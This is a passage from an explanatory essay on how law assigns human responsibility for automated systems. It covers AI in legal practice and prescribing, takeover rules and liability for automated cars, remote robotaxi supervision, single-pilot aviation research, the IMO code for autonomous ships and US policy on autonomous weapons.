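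The act does not define "the practice of law", which can include advising a client or choosing the right form. Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) includes the criticism that a flat ban on delegating such work leaves lawyers little beyond clerical uses of AI. The San Francisco law firm Farella Braun + Martel, in *SB 574 Advances*, doubts that the ban will greatly change how lawyers work. The act's text supports the firm's view, since rules on checking AI's citations would be pointless if lawyers could not use AI for research and drafting. A lawyer defending a tenant against eviction could probably let AI draft the reply to the court, as long as she chose the defence, checked the draft and signed it. An automated service that advised tenants under her name, without her reading the advice, would be delegation under almost any reading of the act.

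The rule is stricter for arbitrators, the private judges whom parties choose to settle a dispute. They may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which offers an AI arbitrator trained on more than 1,500 past construction decisions, opposed the bill. Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an early version that arbitrations based in California could not use this service, and the final wording is no more permissive. The rule for arbitrators is harder to justify than the one for lawyers, because both parties have to choose the AI arbitrator, and two construction companies can judge the risk for themselves.

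### Protection, cost and access

A licence protects people who cannot judge the quality of what they are buying. A patient rarely knows whether a prescription was careless, and a tenant may learn of a missed deadline only when the eviction order arrives. Licensing tests competence before anyone gets hurt and can remove bad practitioners. Liability applies only after harm and helps only those who sue. It has become a stronger substitute for licensing in California, where a law in force since January 2026 stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself, according to Littler's *California's 2026 AI Legislation Wave* (2026). In Utah, the Stanford health-law scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state says it has since had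 the terms clarified.

Reserving work to licensed professionals harms people who cannot get one. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care physicians in at least part of their area, according to Doctronic's proposal. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at the hospital group Intermountain Health who expects up to 40 per cent of today's providers to have retired by 2035. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Low-income Americans often get no legal advice when only lawyers may give it. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that they got no help or not enough with 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems.

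Human control can also make some procedures less safe. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 handbook chapter on medical devices, gives the example of an eye surgery robot that may work too quickly and precisely for a surgeon to supervise in real time. It recommends continuous oversight and later review of results instead.

A state can relieve a shortage by letting more people do the work instead of handing it to software, as Britain has with radiographers. Utah extended the power to prescribe to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others before its AI pilots, but Doctronic argued in its proposal that the shortages persisted. Utah's slides for the medical board also include the idea of licensing the AI itself. The FDA would evaluate its training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would then discipline it much as it does physicians. Discipline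 would be harder to use on an AI, though. A suspended physician's patients can usually find another doctor, but if the board suspended a program that renewed prescriptions for half the state, all of those patients would need a doctor in the same week.

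## Automated driving: who must take over, and how fast

Driving also requires a licence, but lawmakers have let machines take over more of it than of medicine or law. The difficulty is handing control back to the driver. A physician can review a software draft the next day, but a driver who has been answering emails at motorway speed may have to take the wheel within seconds. Road rules therefore specify who must respond when a driving system reaches its limit, how much warning that person gets, and what the car does if nobody responds.

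### Who responds at levels 2, 3 and 4

Most road laws build on the 0-to-5 scale of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering association. The middle levels matter most for handovers.

| Level | What the system does | Who responds when it reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout and may get no warning |
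| 3 | Does all the driving under set conditions | The person in the driver's seat, after a takeover request |
| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself | The system |

At level 2 the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver, and UN Regulation 171, which covers these systems, leaves responsibility with them. At level 3 this person becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' guide *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), such a user must respond both to takeover requests and to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect driving. A burst tyre would be an example, and the user may feel it before the system signals anything.

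Level 3 is controversial because the driver is allowed to stop paying attention but must still take over when the car asks. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, gave up the idea after filming employees in test cars on the motorway. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that they had napped, put on make-up and played with their phones. Supporters answer that the car can stop by itself if the driver doesn't react, but stopping on a motorway is often unsafe.

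### The handover under UN Regulation 157

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways. Fifty-nine parties apply it, according to the *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents about vehicle rules. The original 2020 version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023, published in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h if the car can also change lanes during its own fallback manoeuvre. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

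#### Checking that the driver is available

The car monitors the driver while the system is on. If he leaves his seat for more than a second or unbuckles his belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also have detected, within the last 30 seconds, at least two signs that he is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. Otherwise it must warn him at once and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a takeover request.

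If a car uses the full 30 and 15 seconds and then waits ten more for a response, it can travel for 55 seconds after the driver dozes off, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop. Manufacturers may make their cars react sooner. The system keeps driving throughout, so the delay is dangerous only if something happens that the system cannot handle.

#### The takeover request and the waiting time

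How early the request to take over must come depends on its cause. For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver does nothing. For unexpected roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects them. For most technical failures, it must come immediately.

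| Time after the request | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A visual signal, with a sound or vibration; films and other entertainment on the car's own screens stop; the system goes on driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | The warning becomes more urgent and includes something the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, the car starts its fallback manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |

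The last line sets the earliest moment at which the car may normally begin to stop, but no latest one, so it is not the ten-second deadline for the driver that people often describe. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, such as a loss of power or brakes, the car may begin to stop immediately, which leaves the driver no guaranteed time to take over when he would most need it.

To take over, the driver can press the off switch, or hold the wheel and steer, brake or accelerate. During a takeover request, he can also just hold the wheel while the car confirms that he is looking at the road or the mirrors. This check matters because someone can grab the wheel by reflex without knowing what is in front of him. Once the system is off, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser assistance function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, since the driver might then think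 the car was still doing part of the job. The one exception is that it may reduce its steering support gradually. Emergency braking stays on.

The regulation's introduction says that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules allow two exceptions. The car may weaken or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. Both exceptions are sensible for a driver who wakes up and wrenches the wheel towards a lorry, but they let the car override the driver, and they depend on its sensors being right.

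#### The fallback manoeuvre

The car must stop in the least risky place it can reach, such as the hard shoulder. If it cannot change lanes safely, it stops in its own lane. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. Afterwards the car may not drive off without manual input, and the driver cannot use the system again until restarting the engine.

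A car stopped in a motorway lane is hardly in a safe state under the definitions in TS 8200, the international standard on controllability, because other drivers may hit it. Regulation 157 still allows the stop because the alternatives at that moment are worse.

#### The record

Every car with the system must carry a recorder. It logs when the system turned on and off, each takeover request and its reason, each fallback and emergency manoeuvre, each severe failure, and each time the car suppressed the driver's input. Each entry contains the date, time and software version. The data must survive a crash, and the recorder overwrites the oldest entries when it is full.

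An investigator can thus find out who was driving but little about what the driver was doing, because the recorded events do not include where he was looking or whether he was holding a phone. The recorder also logs times only to the second, so a takeover logged ten seconds after the request may have happened anywhere from just over nine to just under eleven seconds after it. That could matter in a country where the driver becomes liable after a fixed period.

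### How far a car travels in ten seconds

At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres per second, or about 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The table shows the same calculation for 60 km/h, the original limit, and for 95 km/h, the speed for which Germany approved Mercedes-Benz's level 3 system in December 2024.

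| Speed | Distance in 4 seconds | Distance in 10 seconds | Braking distance | Total, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 106 m | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 525 m |

For a planned event at 130 km/h, the car must issue the takeover request at least 525 metres ahead. But the regulation requires a car at that speed to detect things only 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in just over four seconds, so it cannot give ten seconds' notice of a broken-down van it first detects at that range.

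The regulation makes the car responsible for such obstacles, since a rule that expected a surprised driver to avoid the van would not work. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. The 150 metres follow from braking at 5 metres per second squared, which takes about 130 metres. The ten seconds are therefore useful only while the system can keep driving safely, such as when it approaches an exit or rain is getting heavier. The rule for pedestrians is weaker. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a clearly visible person who crosses in front of it, but at higher speeds it need only have strategies to reduce the risk. Pedestrians are not allowed on motorways, but people do get out of broken-down cars.

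### How long drivers take

The broadest evidence comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, who collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, most of them in driving simulators. Takeover time is usually measured from the request until the driver first deliberately brakes or steers. The mean was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or a vibration. They were slower when doing a visual task, and especially when holding a device.

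The last finding shows a weakness in Regulation 157. The car must stop a film playing on its own screen when it issues a takeover request, but it cannot stop the driver from using a phone or reading a book.

Some drivers also take much longer than average to respond, and in the meta-analysis, response times tended to vary more in conditions where the average was long. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator at about 110 km/h, giving them non-emergency takeover requests and letting them choose when to respond. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when the drivers had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading a magazine, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of these drivers would still have been reading when a car under Regulation 157 began to stop, though an escalating alarm would probably have hurried some of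 them.

Timing a takeover only until the driver first touches the wheel also understates how long the driver needs to drive properly again. In a 2018 simulator study by Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues, 90 per cent of distracted drivers had switched off the automation after 7 to 8 seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds for the same share to look at the mirrors and speedometer. In a 2014 study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A driver can thus take over legally within ten seconds and then drive badly for another half a minute. Regulation 157's check that the driver is looking at the road offers some protection, but a driver can look at the road without understanding the traffic.

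Nearly all of these volunteers knew they were in an experiment and expected something to happen. Commuters who have used the system for a year without a single request may be slower, and people in a simulator face no physical danger if they react late. But owners get to know their own car's signals, and practice shortened takeover times in the meta-analysis. The experiments support ten seconds as enough for most alert drivers in an uncomplicated situation, but not for everyone, so the fallback manoeuvre has to work without the driver. The same reasoning applies to setting time budgets for other kinds of system, which is part of testing handovers in general.

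### The driver's duty and liability in national law

The UN rules determine how the car behaves, but each country decides what the driver may do while the car drives itself and who is responsible for an accident. Suppose a commuter is answering emails when his car issues a takeover request because of roadworks, and six seconds later, before he has touched the wheel, the car hits a van. National law determines whether he was allowed to be answering emails and who is responsible for the crash.

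| Place | While the system drives | After a takeover request | Who compensates the van's driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | He may look away but must stay alert enough to take over | He must take over without delay | The keeper of the car, regardless of fault; also the commuter, unless he shows that he was not at fault |
| Great Britain, under the 2024 act | He is not liable for how the car drives | The immunity ends when he takes control or the set period runs out | The car's insurer, which can recover the money from the manufacturer |
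| Japan | He may use a phone or screen if he can take over at once | He must take over immediately | Whoever runs the car, usually its owner, with few defences |
| Shenzhen, China | He must watch the road and be ready to take over | He must take over | The commuter, if his car was at fault; he can then claim against the manufacturer for a defect |

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from traffic while a highly automated system drives. The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver. He must take over without delay when the system asks him to, or when he notices or it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer exist. A driver who hears a police officer's loudspeaker therefore cannot wait for the car to react. The act does not define "without delay" in seconds. The commuter could argue that Regulation 157 gives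 him ten seconds and that he had used six, but a court could reply that the ten seconds are how long the car waits before it stops, and do not entitle him to finish an email.

The victim doesn't have to wait for the answer, because the keeper, the person who holds and uses the car on their own account, is liable even without fault. The act doubled the maximum liability for deaths and injuries to €10 million for accidents with automated systems. The dispute is then between the insurer, the commuter and the manufacturer. The 2017 amendment also requires the car to store its position and the time whenever control changes, the system requests a takeover or a fault occurs. Regulation 157's list of data does not include the position.

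The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the roles more sharply. If a car needs someone able to take over, that person is the "user-in-charge" and cannot commit an offence through the way the car drives itself. The company authorised for the self-driving feature answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user's immunity lasts for a set period after the takeover request, so the commuter would not be prosecuted for the collision if that period was longer than six seconds. Once it ends, he is responsible like any other driver, even if he has not looked up. He is always responsible for matters such as insurance and whether children wear seat belts. The government plans to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. A 2018 act already makes insurers pay people harmed by cars that drive themselves.

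The British rule is clearer for the person in the driver's seat, who knows when his responsibility resumes. It can also be harsher on someone who fails to take over because he has had a stroke, so prosecutors and courts will have to take account of why he did not respond. The German wording allows for such cases from the start, but creates uncertainty for everyone else.

Japan has allowed level 3 since April 2020. Honda sold the first level 3 car there in March 2021, but its system worked only in slow traffic. China has been more cautious. Its industry ministry gave the first level 3 permits in December 2025 to two models, a Changan for traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h and a BAIC Arcfox for fast roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Only designated companies, not private buyers, could use the function. The Shenzhen rules in the table, in force since August 2022, require the person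 in the driver's seat to monitor the surroundings even at level 3. A driver who obeys this rule gets little of the benefit of level 3 but would be better prepared to take over.

In the United States, the states regulate drivers and traffic, while the federal regulator, NHTSA, regulates vehicle safety. State laws can differ on who counts as the operator of an automated vehicle. Florida treats the automated driving system as the operator while it is on. In California, the operator is the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever switched the system on. A fine that would go to the person in the driver's seat in California might therefore go to the manufacturer in Florida. A bill in Congress, H.R. 7390, is intended to replace the differing state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to the law firm Sidley's commentary *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*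 (2026).

### Help from a distance

A level 4 car needs nobody in the driver's seat, but it sometimes stops because it cannot determine how to proceed, for example when a removal van blocks a narrow street. Robotaxi companies employ people who can help such cars over a data link. They usually provide remote assistance, answering a question or suggesting a route while the car does the driving. Remote driving, in which a person steers from a desk, is rarer because it depends on an uninterrupted connection.

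A 2021 amendment to German law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor need not watch all the time. The vehicle must signal when it needs help, propose a manoeuvre and supply the data for judging it. It must also refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people, and bring itself to a safe state if the connection fails. The owner must insure the supervisor against liability. Since April 2023, Japan has issued permits for level 4 services through each prefecture's public safety commission, on condition that a supervisor monitors the vehicle remotely or rides in it. In Britain, companies that run vehicles without a user-in-charge will need an operator's licence.

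The number of cars one person looks after varies widely. Waymo told the US senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed, reported in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars needed help during 2 to 4 per cent of their driving time. China's transport ministry issued guidelines in December 2023 that require at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis.

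These figures describe different jobs. The Chinese officer has to be ready to intervene in the driving, while Waymo's assistants respond to requests from cars that can wait. A general formula calculates how many systems one person can supervise from how often each one needs attention and for how long, but it goes wrong if many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat junctions with dark traffic lights as stop signs, but many requested confirmation first. The requests piled up, and cars stood still in the street. A regulator that sets a ratio should therefore consider the worst hour of the year as well as the average one.

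In some countries, a supervisor who answers a question does not become the driver. In Germany, the technical supervisor is liable if at fault, but the vehicle's keeper also remains liable. In California, police have been able since July 2026 to send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver in the car to fine.

### The UN rules of June 2026

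On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems with the same technical core. It needed two because the big car markets belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted on one set and approved it unanimously, and that 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, approved the other under a 1998 agreement.

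| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Parties include | EU, UK, Japan, South Korea | US, China, Canada and several 1958 parties |
| Legal effect | Binding on the parties that apply it | Each country decides whether to put it into its own law |
| Recognition of foreign approvals | Yes | No |

Under the 1958 agreement, a country that applies a UN regulation must accept another country's approval of a vehicle type as an alternative to its own rules (United Nations, 1959). It must do so "without requiring any further testing, documentation, certification or marking", in the agreement's words as quoted in a World Forum report on GlobalAutoRegs. A car approved by the Japanese authorities can therefore be sold in Germany without a second examination. The 1998 agreement contains no such duty. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New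 United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and must notify the forum if it decides that it cannot.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote, so it should apply from the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gives the period as about a month, which is too short for this procedure.

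#### Proof instead of fixed tests

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes both texts, which apply from level 3 upwards. Manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that an authority or assessor reviews. They must also have an audited safety management system, monitor their cars on the road and report serious incidents. The cars must store safety data, as under Regulation 157.

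AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by a company that sells security software for vehicles, explains that the UN rules distinguish automated driving functions that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. A function that needs one must check that this person is ready before transferring control, and if nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an SAE proposal for the accompanying guidance, would correct earlier wording that let functions without a fallback user meet a lower standard for stopping. Both kinds of function would have to aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules.

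This is a considerable change from Regulation 157, with its fixed times of four, ten and thirty seconds. Sidley notes that the draft global regulation contained no quantitative performance requirements. Under such a text, a manufacturer has to justify its own waiting time with evidence about the intended drivers and roads. A fixed number is easy to check and enforce, but it gives the same ten seconds to an alert driver in a traffic jam and a drowsy one at 130 km/h, and it becomes obsolete when the technology changes. A safety case can account for such differences, but two authorities may judge the same evidence differently.

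Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a lenient judgement by one authority counts in every country that applies the regulation. In January, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also covered the authorities of countries that receive the vehicles. The British delegate replied that it covered only those that grant approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A guidance document should make judgements more uniform, but the forum can adopt it in March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so the first manufacturers could apply for approval before it exists. Richard Damm, who chairs the working party that drafted the rules, told the news agency AFP that they were "not a compromise on safety". The FIA, the international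 federation of motoring organisations, is more cautious. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes the rules as the beginning of a framework that does not yet validate the technology. The drafting group plans amendments, with final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

The new rules also change what a person inside the car can do. Regulation 157 is written for a driver with a wheel and pedals. UN News reports that the forum amended about 90 older regulations at the same time so that they also fit vehicles without traditional controls. Inside Global Tech mentions disabling the manual controls while the system drives as a possible safeguard against misuse. In a vehicle without working manual controls, control lies with the operator's staff, and a passenger who sees a danger may be able to do no more than press a button or make a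 call.

#### What each country still decides

The rules standardise how a manufacturer proves that its system is safe and, among the parties to the 1958 agreement, who must accept that proof. They don't cover whether the person in the driver's seat may read, who pays after a crash, or whether a robotaxi company may operate in a particular city. In Germany, a driverless vehicle also needs a state authority to approve the area where it will run. The car's software must contain a version of each country's traffic law.

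Countries outside the 1958 agreement keep even more freedom. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the global regulation into its own law. American statute requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so a safety case that an authority approves would not fit easily. The global regulation could still influence what American regulators and courts expect of a careful manufacturer. China told the UN working party in January that its national rules would follow the global draft but add more detailed provisions, so a manufacturer that satisfies the global text may have to meet further requirements before it can sell there.

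### One car in several countries

A woman from Stuttgart owns a level 3 car with a German approval under Regulation 157. She drives to London via Strasbourg and Calais, using the system on the motorways. The approval is valid in all three countries, since Germany, France and the UK apply the regulation, but her duties change twice during the trip.

In Germany, a driver using an automated system may turn away from the road but must stay alert, and after an accident she would have to show that she was not at fault. In France, a law in force since September 2022 relieves the driver of criminal liability for the car's driving while the system is on, and can make the manufacturer liable instead. She becomes liable again when she takes over or when the period for taking over ends. Britain has enacted a similar rule but has not yet fully applied it.

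In England, the approval doesn't make her car legally self-driving. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a separate British list of vehicles that count as self-driving. If her model is not on it, she is still the driver when the system is on, and reading an email on the motorway to London would be an offence, even though the car does exactly what it did in France an hour earlier.

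The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic allows countries' rules on automated driving to differ. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an amendment in force since July 2022, an automated driving system counts as meeting this requirement if it complies with the national rules on vehicles and their operation, but only within the territory where those rules apply.

A manufacturer could prevent some mistakes by using the car's position to switch the function off, or change the on-screen instructions, at each border. Regulation 157 does not require the manufacturer to explain a foreign country's rules on reading or liability to the driver. Until the laws converge, the Stuttgart driver has to look up those rules herself. If she cannot find them, the cautious course is to keep watching the road as she would at level 2.

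## Aircraft, ships and weapons: rules that keep a person in command

Aviation and shipping law makes one person responsible for the whole operation, even when another person or an automated system is steering. Because the law requires a person in that role, an airline or shipowner may automate many functions under the commander but not the command itself. Armed forces also have commanders who are responsible for attacks that others carry out.

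These rules make it clear from the start who is responsible. On the road, by contrast, that can depend on the country and on how many seconds have passed since a takeover request. Someone can be responsible under these rules and still be unable to change what happens. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who is blamed for a machine they could barely influence a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. To prevent this, regulators also set rules on crew numbers, information and the means to intervene.

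### Aircraft: a commander and a second pilot

Annex 2 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, which sets out the rules of the air, makes the pilot-in-command responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not". The pilot has final authority over the aircraft and may depart from the rules when safety makes this absolutely necessary. This responsibility remains entirely with the pilot even when an autopilot flies most of the route.

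A separate rule sets the minimum crew. The EU requires two pilots on commercial flights by any turbojet and by any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). Some turboprops may fly with one pilot. The second pilot checks the first and can take over if the first falls ill. A regulator could drop this requirement without changing the command rule, and aircraft manufacturers have asked for a step in that direction.

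#### The study of one pilot at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed reducing the number of pilots on long-haul flights. Two pilots would still be on board, but during the cruise one would sleep for two to two and a half hours while the other flew alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to study whether this could be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

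Rutten and colleagues described how a normal crew handles about two dozen situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or an unruly passenger, and then worked out what would change with one pilot. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an A320 simulator dealt with sleep, fatigue and boredom, and the one in an A350 simulator dealt with normal flight and failures.

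The first problem Rutten and colleagues identified is noticing that the lone pilot is unwell. In an older study with simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot noticed after 90 seconds on average, and after four minutes at most. A second pilot can see sweating or odd inputs and ask a question. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that detects every form of incapacitation, and they expect pilots to reject sensors attached to the body. Software that looks for illogical inputs is little use in the cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. If a cabin attendant looked in every 15 minutes, a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would go unnoticed for seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

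Fatigue makes this worse. In the A320 experiment, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

The sleeping pilot may then be slow to help, because people can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, an effect called sleep inertia. Existing guidance for short naps in the cockpit allows at most 45 minutes' rest, followed by 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot may take control. Many participants in the simulator found it hard to wait a fixed period in an emergency, and thought it especially unrealistic if the person who had just woken up was the commander. The command rule gives the commander a reason to take the controls when, according to the sleep research, she should wait.

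If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically stays alert enough to act for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what had happened and put on a mask. The lone pilot must stay strapped in and cannot go to the toilet, although healthy pilots go about every two hours on average.

A pilot alone also has nobody to catch his mistakes. In one simulated medical emergency, the pilot flying chose the wrong diversion airport, and the pilots noticed the error only when his colleague returned and they went through the decision together.

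Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety, but their evidence does not show that the concept must fail. They could not assess the systems meant to support a lone pilot because the manufacturers had not disclosed the details, and the A320 experiment had few participants. In that experiment, crews dealt with an engine fire just as well after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The conclusion puts the burden of proof on the manufacturers, which seems right when the existing arrangement works well.

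*EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) reports that EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit" that reduces the crew's workload before anyone proposes single-pilot flights. EASA had planned to decide on reduced crews in 2027, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025).

#### EASA's levels for AI

EASA also sorts AI in aviation by how it shares work with people. *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, by Albrecht, Braun and colleagues, lists the levels as assistance, teaming between people and AI, and autonomous AI. The table applies these levels to choosing an airport after an engine failure, an example that does not come from EASA.

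| Level | Who does what | Choosing the airport |
|---|---|---|
| 1A and 1B | The AI informs the pilot or supports a decision | It lists airports within reach, or recommends one |
| 2A | The AI cooperates on tasks the pilot gives it | The pilot picks the airport and the AI plans the route |
| 2B | The AI collaborates towards a shared goal | Both propose airports and adjust the plan together |
| 3A | The AI decides and acts, but a person can override it | It diverts unless the pilot stops it |
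| 3B | The AI decides and acts without any override | It diverts |

A pilot can be the final authority at every level up to 3A, but not at 3B, at least for the function concerned. A 3B system would therefore need either a change to the command rule or a narrow task, such as landing the aircraft after both pilots have passed out. EASA's 2024 guidance for developers covers only levels 1 and 2.

### Ships: a master who may be ashore

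The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every country to ensure that ships under its flag are in the charge of a properly qualified master (the ship's commander) and officers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has now addressed where the master must be.

IMO (2026) announced on 21 May 2026 that it had adopted a safety code for maritime autonomous surface ships (the MASS Code). The code is not binding. It took effect on 1 July and covers cargo ships but not warships. Existing shipping conventions are still binding and assume a crew on board, so a government that wants to let a crewless ship sail can use the code to justify exemptions or equivalent arrangements.

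The code itself, printed in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), keeps a human master responsible in every mode of operation. Its main provisions on the master are:

- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time.
- The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre on land. If anyone is on board, the master should be there too.
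- The navigation system may not use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it.
- The master should receive alerts at all times and have the means to intervene.
- Before taking command from someone else, a master needs enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship.

If two technicians sail on an otherwise crewless container ship to repair a pump, the master has to sail with them. The owner can therefore leave the master ashore only if nobody else is on board.

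The code allows only one place to control the ship at a time. The ship and the centre must both show which place that is, and control must not lapse during a handover. The override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it overrides.

"Immediately" is hard to achieve from land. Albrecht and colleagues point out that ships at sea have little bandwidth and that radio hardly works at all under water, so an operator cannot be expected to supervise every decision of a vessel. The code deals with this mainly through limits set before departure. Each ship has an "operational envelope", which describes where it may go, in what weather and traffic, with what connection to land, and which tasks fall to people or to software. A ship is in a degraded state if one system fails but it can continue within its envelope. If it leaves the envelope, it must enter a fallback state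 that its designers defined and tested beforehand, and if that fails, contingency plans apply.

A fallback state must not itself create an intolerable risk. Stopping is often a poor choice at sea because a ship without propulsion drifts. The risk assessment may therefore require several independent fallbacks. Designers might have the ship hold its position in open water but head for an anchorage when it is near a coast.

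The code is weaker on workload, because its chapter on manning sets no maximum number of ships per master. The authorities must approve a staffing plan for a centre that runs several ships, and may review that approval when the centre adds a second ship. But ten ships in the same storm could all need the same master at once, much as Waymo's cars needed help at the same time during the San Francisco power cut. Authorities may also accept remote work in place of sea service when a master renews a certificate, so some masters may eventually command ships from land without having been to sea for many years. They would need the same qualifications as other masters, plus training in remote operation, but it is unclear whether this would preserve their feel for how a ship behaves in heavy weather.

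IMO plans to gather experience before it makes the rules binding. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives 1 July 2030 as the latest date for adopting a mandatory code, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* records that several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036.

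### Weapons: how much judgement a commander must exercise

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets by itself, using its sensors and a stored description of the target. The person who activated it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A weapon can meet this definition without using AI, but a drone whose pilot chooses each target remotely does not.

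The laws of war already apply to these weapons. Those who plan or decide on an attack must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries disagree about whether these rules are enough.

The American military's rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot, and American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts from this review some weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if a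 human operator supervises them and they do not select people as targets.

The directive is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress, although the defence committees must be told of any change within 30 days.

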